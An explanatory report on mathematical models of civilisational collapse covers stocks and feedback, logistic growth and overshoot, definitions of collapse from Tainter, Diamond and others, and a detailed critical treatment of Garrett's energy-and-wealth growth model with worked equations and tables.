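# Mathematical models of civilisational collapse from resource limits and decay

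## What do these models describe, and what counts as collapse?

Mathematical models of civilisational collapse are sets of equations that track a society's population, wealth, energy use and natural resources over time. Researchers use them to find out when a society keeps growing, when it levels off or declines, and when it has become so fragile that a drought or a war could end it. The first large models dealt with the modern world rather than ancient empires. Roman (2023) recounts in *Theories and Models* that Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a modelling method called system dynamics in the mid-1950s, and that the Club of Rome, a group of economists and scientists, later asked him to apply it to the whole planet. That work led to World3, the computer model behind the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Much smaller models, some with only two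 equations, became common after the late 1990s, when the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor published one of Easter Island.

Large or small, the models share a handful of ideas, and a village beside a forest is enough to show all of them.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

The villagers and the trees are both stocks, meaning amounts that accumulate. Births, deaths, regrowth and felling are flows, the rates at which a stock grows or shrinks. In *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth*, the atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett (2013) compares this to a bathtub. When the tap and the drain run at equal rates, water keeps moving through the tub but its level stays the same. Similarly, a village of constant size may have many births and deaths.

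Feedback occurs when the size of a stock affects its own flows. In a reinforcing loop, growth leads to more growth, as with compound interest. More villagers have more babies, who grow up and have babies of their own. A balancing loop counteracts growth. More villagers burn more wood, the forest thins, fuel and game run short, and the village stops growing or shrinks. Thomas Malthus described a balancing loop of this kind in 1798, with food as the limiting resource. Ester Boserup, writing on farming under population pressure, added a reinforcing loop in which more people invent better methods and better methods feed more people. Roman draws both loops in a single diagram and suggests that they may work on different timescales, so invention can delay a Malthusian shortage for a long time without necessarily preventing it. Much of the debate over limits is about which loop dominates and for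 how long.

Feedback loops also take time to act. A baby needs about fifteen years to become a possible parent, and the Club of Rome team noted that some pollutants take up to twenty years to show their effect on health. Such delays cause most of the trouble in a fast-growing village but matter little in one that barely changes.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

Start the village with 100 people and let it grow by a constant fraction $r$ of itself each year. Its population $P$ then obeys

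$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP, \qquad P(t) = 100\,e^{rt}.$$

This is exponential growth. Its doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$, or about 35 years at 2% a year (the usual shortcut is 70 divided by the percentage), and it stays the same however large the village gets. People find this hard to grasp intuitively. In a riddle that the Club of Rome team retells, a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover its pond on the thirtieth day, yet half the water is still clear on the twenty-ninth. The team also uses chromium as an example. The reserves known around 1970 would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use at the time, but 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. With the same growth in use, five times the reserves would last only 154 years.

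Now give the village a ceiling $K$ of 1,000 people, and multiply its growth by the share of room still left:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = rP\left(1 - \frac{P}{K}\right).$$

While the village is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. Growth peaks at five people a year when the village reaches 500, and stops at 1,000. The population follows an S-shaped curve, called logistic growth.

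| Year | Exponential, 2% a year | Logistic, same start, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 201 | 183 |
| 100 | 739 | 451 |
| 200 | 5,460 | 858 |
| 300 | 40,343 | 978 |

After a generation the two villages differ by only 18 people, which is within the error of a bad census. It is therefore hard to tell from early growth whether a population has an upper limit, or what that limit is.

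It is debatable whether the idea of a fixed ceiling suits human beings. William Catton defined carrying capacity in 1980 as the largest population that a habitat can support indefinitely, and added that for humans one must first specify the technology and organisation. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, remarks that this qualifier may make the concept moot. People respond to shortages by changing their technology and organisation, so the ceiling can move.

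### Overshoot, equilibrium and cycles

The logistic village never passes 1,000 people because its growth slows as soon as crowding begins. A real forest doesn't slow growth so promptly. Suppose it holds 50,000 trees and regrows 1,000 a year for as long as it stands, and each villager burns one tree a year. Regrowth supports 1,000 people, the same ceiling as before, but the villagers can also burn the standing trees, so their population can keep growing past that number. Growing at 2% a year, they reach 1,000 in year 115. Twenty-five years later there are 1,650 of them, and 85% of the trees still stand. They burn the last tree in year 172, when the village has more than 3,100 people. Regrowth has then ended too, so the number of people the land can support has fallen from 1,000 to almost zero.

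That is overshoot, meaning growth past the level that resources can support for long, followed by a fall. The Club of Rome team distinguished it from a smooth approach to the limit. They also distinguished a population that overshoots and dies back to the old limit from one that lowers the limit by damaging its resources, as deer or goats do when they overgraze their range. The village is an example of the second kind.

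Delay alone can produce a milder overshoot, even when the ceiling is fixed. If growth in the logistic equation responds to the crowding of $\tau$ years ago instead of today's, the outcome depends on $r\tau$, the growth rate times the delay. Below about 0.37, the village still rises to its ceiling without overshooting. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots, falls back and settles, and above 1.57 it keeps swinging up and down indefinitely. Those thresholds correspond to delays of about 18 and 79 years at 2% growth, and about 5 and 22 years at 7%. The Club of Rome team compared this to driving, where a longer lag between seeing the road and the car's response requires a slower speed.

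An equilibrium is a state in which all the stocks have stopped changing. The logistic village has two equilibria. The one at 1,000 people is stable, because if a fever kills 50, the gap halves about every 35 years. The one at zero is unstable, because a few settlers are enough to start growth. Unstable equilibria matter most when they lie between two stable ones. Suppose seedlings need shade, so that a forest of more than 2,000 trees recovers if left alone and a smaller one dies out. Forests cut to 2,100 and 1,900 trees look much the same when the felling stops, but only the larger one will recover.

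The numbers of villagers and trees can also rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey. Plentiful trees feed a growing village, the village strips the forest, hunger shrinks the village, and the forest recovers. *Modes of growth in dynamic systems* (Garrett, 2012) derives a version in which small disturbances behave like a damped oscillator, such as a pendulum with friction, so each swing is smaller than the last.

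Noise is random variation that modellers add to represent wars, droughts and epidemics. Its effect depends on the equilibrium. Chance deaths have little effect on the village at 1,000, but a storm that fells 150 trees causes the forest of 2,100 to die out. The World3 modellers left such events out, which they argued let growth in their model continue longer than it probably could in reality.

### Four families of model

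Garrett treats the world economy as one physical system that consumes energy to grow and to offset decay, the loss of what people have built as things wear out and rust and people die and forget. Population-and-resource models describe people living off a natural resource that can regrow, much like the village. The best known is HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics, 2014). World3 combines population, industry, farming, resources and pollution in one simulation, which has 16 state variables and 80 fixed parameters by Roman's count. The last family of models puts into equations Tainter's argument in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, and that each further step brings a smaller benefit.

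| Model family | What it tracks | What collapse looks like in it |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett's energy model | Accumulated wealth (the sum of all past world production), power consumption, energy reserves, decay | The growth rate of wealth turns negative |
| HANDY and its relatives | Commoners, elites, nature, wealth (fewer stocks in the simpler versions) | Population falls steeply, in the worst runs to zero |
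| World3 | Population, capital, food, non-renewable resources, pollution | Industrial output peaks and falls, and population follows |
| Formal versions of Tainter | Complexity, its benefits and its costs | Complexity drops fast |

The right-hand column holds four different events. A reader who hears that "the models predict collapse" has not yet learned which one.

### What counts as collapse

Tainter defines a society as collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means the number of distinct roles, institutions and controls that a society maintains. The level counts as established only if the society had held it, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter classes the Carolingian Empire as an unsuccessful attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse. The loss counts as rapid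 only if it takes no more than a few decades, and Tainter treats anything slower as weakness and decline. The definition does not include population loss. Tainter's first case is the Western Chou dynasty in China, whose capital fell to northerners in 771 BC. China then lacked political unity for more than five centuries, but Confucius and the competing schools of classical Chinese philosophy belong to that period.

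Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), in a passage Tainter quotes, puts population first, defining collapse as a drastic decrease in population or in political, economic or social complexity, over a considerable area and for an extended time. Either kind of loss is enough, so the two writers disagree about particular places. Diamond discusses the failed settlements on Pitcairn and Henderson, two small, remote Pacific islands, among the collapses. Tainter does not count them, because nobody could have lived there for long without supplies from elsewhere. He adds that if the resupply of the International Space Station failed, no historian would draw lessons from the fate of the astronauts.

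Modellers mostly settle the question by choosing a variable they can compute. Some ecologists have moved the same way. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, drop complexity from their definition because it is so often impossible to measure. They set four conditions instead:

- The system loses its identity, meaning the key actors, parts and connections that made it that system.
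- It loses them fast, which for human societies typically means within 25 years.
- The loss is substantial.
- The effects last longer than a generation.

The first condition requires naming what has collapsed. Cumming and Peterson point out that people who argue about the fall of Rome tacitly mean the Western Empire, since the Eastern one continued.

Their own examples show how much speed matters. Detroit went from about 2 million people in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013. The lowland Maya population of Guatemala fell by more than 90% between roughly AD 790 and 890. Spread evenly, those losses are about 1.7% and 2.3% a year, and both took far longer than 25 years. If a whole country shrank as Detroit did while its courts, ministries and professions carried on, it would have collapsed by Diamond's definition, for which a drastic fall in population is enough, but not by Tainter's, because its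 institutions would still be there. A modeller who waits for the population to reach zero would not call this a collapse, while one who watches for shrinking wealth would have called it one in the first year that wealth fell.

*How Civilizations Fall* objects that many of the cases in Tainter's own book took centuries, which is hard to reconcile with his time limit. Mycenaean Greece is one case that strains the limit. By Tainter's figures, its occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh, which few people would call mere decline. The objection also has some force for modelling, because mechanisms such as soil loss or rising upkeep may take many generations to do their damage, and a strict limit of a few decades would exclude them by definition.

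Whether collapse is bad is a separate question. *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, from the University of British Columbia, observes that the colonial empires of the mid-twentieth century collapsed by any definition based on hierarchy, and that most people would celebrate this. It proposes reserving the word "collapse" for a society's loss of the collective capacity to meet its population's basic needs. None of the four model families tracks this capacity directly, though food per person in World3 comes close.

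Collapse can be defined as a large, fast and lasting loss of population, wealth or social complexity. This working definition covers all four families of models, but it is useful only if writers specify each time which of the three losses they mean.

### Explaining a mechanism and forecasting a date

The Club of Rome team used World3 to study the general behaviour of the system (levelling off, oscillation, or overshoot and collapse), and said the exact timing of events in its runs was not meaningful. They compared this to throwing a ball into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where and when it lands takes measurements of the throw, the wind and the ball.

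In the village model, changing the numbers changes when the trees run out, but the population still overshoots. Doubling the standing forest to 100,000 trees, with the same regrowth, delays the loss of the last tree by 18 years, when the village has about 4,500 people instead of 3,100. Halving the population growth rate to 1% makes the original forest last until year 316 instead of year 172. Overshoot remains in every version because of how the feedback loops connect. A larger population adds more people, and nothing slows that growth until the trees are gone. Villagers who counted their trees and adjusted early would change those loops and never overshoot.

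The Club of Rome team made a loose forecast alongside its more modest claims. It wrote that, without major change in the system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This forecast depends on estimates of resources and pollution as well as on the model's feedback loops.

Claims about mechanism and dated forecasts need different evidence. A claim about mechanism depends on whether its feedback loops are real, which one can test by checking, for example, whether hungry villagers have fewer children. A dated forecast also needs the right numbers, and a good match with the past doesn't guarantee them. Roman warns that the most detailed simulations, which follow individual people or households, risk becoming sophisticated curve-fitting, since many other settings might reproduce the same history just as well. Tainter, by Roman's account,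 doubts that quantitative models can capture social complexity at all. The historian Peter Turchin takes the opposite view, that a discipline usually matures only once it has mathematical theory, and that verbal reasoning tends to mislead when feedback and time lags are involved.

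## How can a civilisation be modelled as a flow of energy and matter?

The village model counted people and trees separately. *No way out?* (Garrett, 2012) instead treats civilisation as one well-mixed whole, with no nations, industries, workers or machines, and tracks only the energy it uses and the matter it contains. Garrett concedes in *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2014) that a global model cannot be used to study unemployment in the European Union or trade between the United States and China. He defends the approach by comparing it with forecasting in his own field. Nobody forecasts local weather more than a week or so ahead, but climate scientists forecast the world's average temperature a century ahead, because a coarse average can be predictable even when its details are not.

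The model has a physical half, which is meant to describe anything that grows by taking in energy and matter, and an economic half, which expresses that growth in money.

### Energy in, matter in

Civilisation consumes energy at a rate $a$, mostly by burning fuel, and gives it off as heat at a rate $d$. Each unit of matter that it adds to itself, such as cement, copper, steel or timber, takes an amount of energy $e$ to extract and put in place. Dividing by $e$ converts the energy flows into flows of matter, so matter comes in at a rate $j_a = a/e$ and leaves at a rate $j_d = d/e$. The total amount of matter in civilisation, $N$, changes by the difference:

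$$\frac{dN}{dt} = j_a - j_d = \frac{a-d}{e}.$$

As with the bathtub, equal flows leave the size unchanged, so civilisation grows only when consumption exceeds dissipation.

Garrett illustrates this with a pot of boiling water. Once the water reaches 100°C, the stove's heat stops warming it and turns it into vapour instead. Here $e$ is the latent heat, about 2.3 million joules per kilogram, so a two-kilowatt ring makes about 0.9 grams of vapour a second. At a steady simmer, bubbles burst at the top as fast as they form at the bottom, so the amount of vapour in the pot stays constant. Turning up the heat makes bubbles form faster than they burst, and vapour builds up until the two rates are equal again at a rolling boil.

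The decay parameter is the ratio of loss to intake:

$$\delta = \frac{j_d}{j_a}.$$

A city that takes in 100 tonnes of material a year and loses 60 has a $\delta$ of 0.6 and grows by 40 tonnes. At $\delta = 1$ it replaces what it loses, and above 1 it shrinks. Garrett cites an estimate that rust and war have destroyed 10% of the steel accumulated in the twentieth century, which would put the average $\delta$ for steel at roughly 0.1.

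The first equality in the growth equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any stock. The second assumes that a unit of matter takes away as much energy when it leaves as was needed to bring it in. That is true of the pot, where each escaping molecule carries off its latent heat. But a collapsing warehouse does not give back the energy used to build it, and much of the fuel a city burns warms houses and moves lorries without adding any matter. Garrett's $e$ combines all these effects in one number, since in practice it is total energy use divided by total intake of materials. This average can change from year to year, whereas latent heat is a fixed property of water.

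### Why a large droplet grows slowly

The model also needs a rule for how fast energy and matter flow in. Garrett takes this rule from cloud physics and derives it from Fick's law, which states that a substance diffuses from where it is concentrated to where it is scarce, and diffuses faster when the concentration gradient is steeper.

Consider a droplet of radius $r$ in air that contains surplus water vapour. A larger droplet has more surface to catch vapour, in proportion to $r^2$. But the vapour thins out towards the droplet over a distance comparable to its radius, so a larger droplet also has a gentler gradient, in proportion to $1/r$. Multiplying the two gives the inflow:

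$$j = 4\pi r^2 \times \mathcal{D}\,\frac{\Delta n}{r} = 4\pi r\,\mathcal{D}\,\Delta n,$$

where $\Delta n$ is the surplus vapour density and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how readily vapour diffuses. The inflow therefore depends on the droplet's radius, and not on its area or volume. Since the amount of water $N$ grows as the cube of the radius, the inflow is proportional to $N^{1/3}$ times the available reserve of vapour.

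A droplet with twice the radius holds eight times the water but takes in only twice as much vapour, so its percentage growth rate is a quarter as high. Each doubling of the radius takes four times as long as the one before. Garrett calls this a law of diminishing returns, because new intake is diluted in everything the droplet has already taken in. Tainter uses "diminishing returns" differently, for the benefits of added complexity. With a steady reserve and no losses, growth that starts at 6% a year would slow to 3% after 25 years and 1.5% after 75.

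Ecologists usually write such flows differently. In the standard equations for predators and prey, the flow is proportional to the product of the two populations, and some models of oil depletion do the same with consumption and reserves. The system's percentage growth then depends only on the reserve, not on the system's own size. Garrett objects that simple multiplication treats the system and its reserve as perfectly mixed, which would make them indistinguishable. He also says it contradicts the observation that the growth of droplets, animals and plants slows as they get bigger. The first objection is weaker, because predators and prey can be told apart even when they are thoroughly mixed.

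### The growth rate

For civilisation, let $R$ be the reserve of available energy. Consumption is then

$$a = \alpha k\,N^{1/3} R,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant for the speed of the flow and $k$ is a constant for the shape of the system. Dividing by $e$ gives the intake of matter, and a fraction $1-\delta$ of that intake is left after losses. Because consumption goes as the cube root of size, it grows a third as fast as size does. Garrett writes its growth rate as $\eta$:

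$$\eta = \frac{1}{3}\,\frac{(1-\delta)\,j_a}{N} \;\propto\; \frac{(1-\delta)\,R}{N^{2/3}\,e}.$$

A civilisation grows faster when its energy reserves are large, when materials take little energy to obtain and when little decays. It grows more slowly the larger it is. Halving the reserve or doubling the energy needed to obtain materials halves the growth rate, and an eightfold increase in size cuts the rate to a quarter.

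The same increase in decay lowers growth more when decay is already high. A rise in $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers growth by about 6%, but a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 halves it. So a civilisation that spends nearly all its intake on replacement has little margin for a bad decade.

The formula assumes that the reserve stays constant while the system grows. If the reserve expands by 1% a year, consumption should grow one percentage point faster than $\eta$, because $a$ is proportional to $R$. Garrett's 2012 paper has a separate term for the reserve's growth. His 2013 paper defines $\eta$ with the reserve fixed, then uses the same symbol for the whole growth rate of energy use. The two meanings agree only while reserves hold steady. The discrepancy doesn't change whether each factor speeds up or slows down growth, but it does affect numerical results for periods when reserves are expanding, such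 as an oil boom.

### Does a civilisation have a surface?

The theory agrees well with observations of rain formation in clouds, although this does not show that the same law governs cities. Garrett calculates that the growth of droplets in a small cumulus cloud should stop slowing and become explosive, through collisions between droplets, once some of them exceed a radius of about 20 micrometres. Observers commonly find that warm clouds need droplets of this size to produce rain.

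Civilisation has no obvious surface, because the mines, wells, dams and fields that supply its energy are scattered among the places that use it, and pipelines and cables join them over thousands of kilometres. Garrett argues that the law needs only an effective length. A snowflake, for example, has no single radius, but its growth depends on a length that physicists calculate in the same way as electrical capacitance. For civilisation, he proposes the combined length of its networks, including roads, shipping lanes, communication links and personal relationships. This is a reasonable picture of how a society reaches its resources, but it remains an analogy because Garrett does not derive a diffusion law for these networks.

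The exact power of one third also requires that the system keep its shape as it grows. Garrett holds the shape constant $k$ fixed, partly for simplicity and partly because no available statistics describe the shape of a civilisation. His comparison with living organisms gives some reason for doubt. Animals distribute energy through branching networks, as societies do, and their energy use rises roughly as the three-quarters power of body mass, a pattern the biologist Max Kleiber described in the 1930s. If civilisation followed that rule, an eightfold increase in size would reduce its growth rate to about 60% of the original, compared with 25% under Garrett's rule. Any power below one produces diminishing returns, but their severity depends on how closely a civilisation resembles the droplet.

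The analogy with vapour also leaves out human choice. Surplus vapour condenses on a droplet automatically, but a country may leave accessible coal in the ground because gas is cheaper. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the reserve doubles consumption at once. Garrett counts only reserves in $R$, meaning the energy that people can reach with current technology and under current politics. That makes the rule more plausible, but it also makes $R$ partly an economic quantity, since prices affect what is worth extracting.

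The analogy is loosest where Garrett explains why $e$ might fall. A stiff bond joins the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule, so at room temperature they can't vibrate separately, and the molecule has fewer independent ways to store energy. Garrett suggests that trade, cars and English as a common language have made civilisation similarly "stiff", so that spreading new materials through it takes less energy. A shared language may well make trade cheaper, but Garrett gives no method for counting a society's independent motions, so this part of the theory can explain a fall in $e$ only after the fact.

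### From matter to money

Garrett describes $\alpha$ and $k$ as unknown, so the growth formula alone cannot give a figure for any real year. To connect it with economic statistics, he takes accumulated wealth $C$, the running total of world production $Y$ after adjustment for inflation, and ties it to energy use with a single constant, $\lambda$:

$$C(t) = \int_0^t Y(t')\,dt', \qquad a = \lambda C.$$

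Garrett first proposed this link in *Are there basic physical constraints on future anthropogenic emissions of carbon dioxide?* (2009). He estimates $\lambda$ at 7.1 watts per thousand dollars of accumulated wealth, at 2005 prices. In 2010, accumulated wealth $C$ was 2,352 trillion dollars and the world was consuming 16.9 trillion watts.

If $\lambda$ is constant, wealth and energy use must grow at the same percentage rate, $\eta$. Production is the amount added to wealth each year, so

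$$Y = \frac{dC}{dt} = \eta C = \frac{1}{\lambda}\frac{da}{dt}.$$

Garrett estimates $\eta$ at about 2.2% a year around 2010. At that rate, production is about 52 trillion dollars a year, and each year's production raises the world's power demand by about 370 billion watts.

The last part of the equation ties production to the growth of energy use, not its level. If world energy use stayed constant, the equation would give zero real production even with every factory running, because in Garrett's view the factories would only be offsetting decay. Hanley (2025), in *Toward better understanding of energy in economics*, calls this result a mathematical fallacy because dividing production by zero energy growth gives no constant, but the equation involves no such division. A long period of flat energy use with ordinary real output would refute the equation.

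Thermodynamics does not supply the constant $\lambda$, since none of its laws involves money. Garrett reasons that people ultimately value the ability to keep their activities going, which takes power. He presents this link between money and power as a hypothesis that data could falsify. The second part of his work, *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016), suggests that $\lambda$ may be a kind of psychological constant linking human perception to energy flows, and states that the model's validity as an economic tool rests only on the observed ratio. The monetary part of the model could therefore be right even if the droplet analogy were wrong, or the reverse.

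Hanley argues that $\lambda$ cannot be constant, because a snowflake grows by one unchanging mechanism, whereas the world economy contains more than 359 million firms that keep changing their products and processes. But this doesn't rule out a constant $\lambda$, since the average of many changing parts can be steady, as the pressure of a gas can be while its molecules move. Hanley also treats $\lambda$ as energy per dollar of yearly output, a ratio that Garrett doesn't claim is constant. Still, Hanley is right that a droplet's steady growth mechanism gives no reason to expect a steady $\lambda$ in an economy, and only measurements can show whether $\lambda$ is steady.

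### Why a hamburger counts as wealth

Standard growth theory, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow in 1956, divides output into consumption and investment. Only investment adds to capital, and depreciation reduces it. Garrett's $C$ includes consumption as well as investment. By his figures, it therefore equals about 45 years of production at the 2010 rate, while a conventional estimate of the capital stock equals only a few years' worth.

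In *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012), Garrett argues that everything an economy produces influences its future, including what people consume. A hamburger keeps someone alive and working and leaves a pleasant memory. The figs and barley that ancient Greeks ate helped, in a small way, to build the monuments, culture and population on which modern Greece rests. He also argues that value lies in connections rather than objects. A gold brick lost in the desert is worth nothing, and houses and people need each other, so he sees little sense in separating labour from capital.

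He bases this on the second law of thermodynamics, which he takes to forbid any system that is isolated in space or time. The law doesn't support this claim. It states that the entropy of an isolated system never falls, which doesn't determine what a meal is worth or how quickly its influence fades. It is easy to accept that ancient barley had some effect on the present, but the model requires a dollar's worth of barley eaten in antiquity to add as much to today's energy demand as a dollar's worth of steel made last year. By the same rule, a five-dollar hamburger permanently raises the world's power consumption by about 0.036 watts.

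The ancient past contributes less to the total than these examples suggest. According to *Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020), which calls accumulated wealth $W$, production from 1980 to 2017 accounts for 60% of everything civilisation has ever produced. The main dispute is over recent consumption, which makes up most of modern output.

In *Interactive comment on "No way out?"*, the referee Herrmann-Pillath (2011) liked the thermodynamics of *No way out?* but objected to its economics. He argued that adding up a flow gives a stock only if nobody consumes anything, and that Garrett should have used accumulated net investment instead. Garrett (2011), in a reply under the same title, answered that every stock in physics is an accumulation of flows. That is correct, but the accumulation has to include outflows, just as the water in a bathtub is what has come out of the tap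 minus what has drained away. For $C$ to be a stock in this sense, losses must be subtracted, and Garrett relies on the adjustment for inflation to do this.

### Inflation as decay

Economists distinguish nominal output, at the prices of the day, from real output, which removes the effect of rising prices. Garrett gives the difference a physical meaning. He writes nominal output as $\beta C$ and subtracts a loss, $\gamma C$:

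$$Y = (\beta - \gamma)\,C, \qquad \beta = \frac{j_a}{3N}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{j_d}{3N}.$$

The inflation rate $i$ is roughly the share of nominal output that the adjustment removes, so

$$i \approx \frac{\gamma}{\beta} = \frac{j_d}{j_a} = \delta.$$

In this interpretation, inflation measures decay. When storms, wars or old age destroy buildings, machines and skills, people's money is backed by less and buys less. The loss may also appear as unemployment. If oil becomes scarce, for example, car workers and their factories still exist, but fewer people want what they make. Garrett cautions that ordinary price inflation may not perfectly match inflation as he defines it.

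Herrmann-Pillath called the idea simply wrong, because inflation is a purely monetary phenomenon and depreciation is a loss from the capital stock. Garrett replied that prices also rise after natural disasters and oil shortages, and asked how inflation could exist worldwide when there is no central bank outside the planet. Physical scarcity can raise prices, but governments can also raise them by printing money even if no buildings are lost, so inflation cannot measure only decay.

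National accounts don't make the subtraction that Garrett needs, either. Gross domestic product includes the replacement of things that have worn out, even after adjusting for inflation. Suppose a town builds a bridge for a million dollars, loses it in a flood and rebuilds it at the same real cost. Accumulated wealth, as Garrett calculates it, rises by two million dollars, but the town has only one bridge. His method would give the right total only if the flood raised prices by just enough to offset the cost of the first bridge.

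Inflation and the decay parameter also have different units. Inflation is a rate per unit of time, so 3% a year is about 0.25% a month, whereas the decay parameter is a ratio of two flows and is the same whether measured monthly or yearly. Setting the two equal works only if the year has some special physical status. Their sizes also differ. Around 2010 the world had roughly 140 million births and 55 million deaths a year, so the decay parameter for people alone was about 40%, while world inflation was a few per cent.

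The idea is even harder to apply to earlier centuries. The economist Blair Fix, whose review appears in Hanley's *Summary and collation of responses to reviewers* (2025), doubted that global inflation is a meaningful concept and pointed out that most economic activity in the distant past involved no money.

The decay parameter remains valid despite these objections, because engineers and demographers can estimate losses of steel, housing and people without using prices. The objections are a bigger problem for accumulated wealth, $C$. If inflation does not measure decay, $C$ is a running total of everything people have ever produced, including things that have since burned down or worn out, and only empirical evidence can justify linking it to energy use.

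## When does growth in the energy model speed up, level off or turn into lasting decline?

Garrett's formula for the growth rate of wealth, $\eta$, describes a single moment, but the four quantities in it change over time: energy reserves $R$, decay $\delta$, the energy cost of materials $e$ and accumulated size $N$. Garrett therefore takes the logarithm of the formula and differentiates it, which gives an equation for how the growth rate itself changes:

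$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = \eta_{\text{tech}}\,\eta - 2\eta^2.$$

The term $-2\eta^2$ is the law of diminishing returns. Size grows three times as fast as energy use, at $3\eta$, and the growth rate is inversely proportional to $N^{2/3}$, so it falls at a relative rate of two-thirds of $3\eta$, or $2\eta$. A civilisation growing at 2% a year loses 4% of that rate each year, so after one year it would be growing at 1.92%. One growing at 1% loses 2% of its rate each year, so faster growth slows more quickly.

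The other term contains technological change, $\eta_{\text{tech}}$, which has three parts:

$$\eta_{\text{tech}} = \frac{d\ln(1-\delta)}{dt} + \frac{d\ln R}{dt} - \frac{d\ln e}{dt}.$$

- Decay falls when people live longer or build with steel instead of wood, so that more of each year's new material is left after losses. Disasters and wars have the opposite effect.
- Reserves expand when people discover energy faster than they use it. If reserves equal 50 years of consumption, adding 4 percentage points to $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ takes discoveries three times as large as consumption. Discoveries that only match consumption add nothing.
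- Materials become cheaper in energy when, for example, miners and loggers replace human and animal muscle with diesel engines.

"Technological change" has an unusual meaning here. It includes the discovery of new oil, but includes inventions only if they affect decay, reserves or the energy needed to produce materials.

### The growth rate levels off, but wealth does not

The equation has the same form as the one for the logistic village, with the growth rate in place of the population. If $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is constant and positive, a growth rate that starts low traces an S-shaped curve and levels off at $\eta_{\text{tech}}/2$. Wealth then grows exponentially at that rate, without limit. With $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ at 4%, for example, wealth ends up growing at 2% a year and doubling every 35 years. Resource limits enter the equation only by lowering $\eta_{\text{tech}}$, so holding $\eta_{\text{tech}}$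 constant at a positive value means assuming that those limits never bind.

The full solution depends on the starting growth rate $\eta_0$ and on a ratio that Garrett calls the growth number, $G$:

$$\eta(t) = \frac{G\,\eta_0}{1+(G-1)\,e^{-\eta_{\text{tech}}t}}, \qquad G = \frac{\eta_{\text{tech}}}{2\eta_0}.$$

The growth number compares technological change with the drag from diminishing returns. When it equals one, they cancel and growth stays constant. Garrett first derived a number of this kind for growing systems in general, including cloud droplets that turn into rain. Applied to civilisation, it separates four modes, one of which has two versions:

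| Mode | Starting growth | Growth number | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Positive | Above 1 | Rises to $\eta_{\text{tech}}/2$ |
| Diminishing returns, technology improving | Positive | Between 0 and 1 | Falls to $\eta_{\text{tech}}/2$ |
| Diminishing returns, technology declining | Positive | Below 0 | Falls towards zero |
| Decay | Negative | Above 1 | Recovers towards zero |
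| Collapse | Negative | Below 1 | Falls without limit |

Identifying the mode requires knowing the growth number and whether wealth is growing or shrinking at the start, because the growth number is above one in both innovation and decay.

### How much wealth each path produces

Garrett gives a formula for wealth that assumes a constant innovation rate, meaning that the growth rate rises by the same percentage every year. This is a different assumption from constant $\eta_{\text{tech}}$. With constant $\eta_{\text{tech}}$, a short calculation gives accumulated wealth $C$. The quantity $\eta C^2$ grows at $(\eta_{\text{tech}} - 2\eta) + 2\eta$, which is simply $\eta_{\text{tech}}$. It is also half the rate of change of $C^2$, because $dC/dt = \eta C$. Integrating gives

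$$C = C_0\sqrt{1+\frac{2\eta_0}{\eta_{\text{tech}}}\left(e^{\eta_{\text{tech}}t}-1\right)},$$

or $C = C_0\sqrt{1+2\eta_0 t}$ when $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is zero.

The formula and figures below were derived for this report from Garrett's equation. Of these, Garrett gives only the rise from 1% to 2% in the first row, as an example. The fourth case has two rows because its outcome depends strongly on technology.

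| Case | Starting growth | $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ | Growth after 50 years | Wealth after 50 years (start = 1) | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 1.76% | 2.05 | Wealth grows at 2% a year |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0.67% | 1.73 | Wealth grows ever more slowly |
| 3 | 0.5% | −1% | 0.22% | 1.18 | Wealth levels off at 1.41 |
| 4a | −0.1% | −1% | −0.07% | 0.96 | Wealth levels off at 0.89 |
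| 4b | −0.1% | 3% | −0.58% | 0.88 | Wealth reaches zero after about 92 years |

In case 1, wealth doubles in 49 years and doubles again in the next 37. After a century, it is 5.3 times its starting value. With the same start, Garrett's formula for constant innovation gives 24 times. Under that formula, the growth rate would by then have passed 7% a year, and keeping it rising would require an $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ of nearly 17%. The formula is therefore unreliable beyond a few decades.

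Case 2 shows the effect of diminishing returns alone. Wealth doubles in 75 years, then takes another 300 years to double again. The droplet growing in a steady supply of vapour follows the same curve.

In case 3, even a century or more of declining technology leaves civilisation richer than it began, provided that the decline comes from rising decay or from materials that take more energy to obtain. Shrinking reserves do more damage because they reduce energy use directly as well as through declining technology. Garrett's growth-rate equation leaves out the direct effect. If energy use again starts out growing at 0.5% a year, but reserves shrink by 1% a year and nothing else changes, the two effects together make energy use peak after about 12 years at 3% above its starting level. A century after the start, energy use is 37% below that level, and wealth has fallen just as far if its ratio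 to energy use stays fixed.

### When does GDP rise?

Wealth and yearly production can move in opposite directions in this model. Production is $Y = \eta C$, so its growth rate is the growth rate of wealth plus the percentage change in that growth rate. Substituting the equation for $\eta$ gives

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \eta + \frac{d\ln\eta}{dt} = \eta_{\text{tech}} - \eta.$$

World GDP therefore rises only while $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ exceeds $\eta$. If a civilisation's wealth is growing at 2% a year, an $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ above 4% raises that growth rate. Between 2% and 4%, the growth rate of wealth falls but GDP still rises. Below 2%, GDP falls even though wealth is still increasing.

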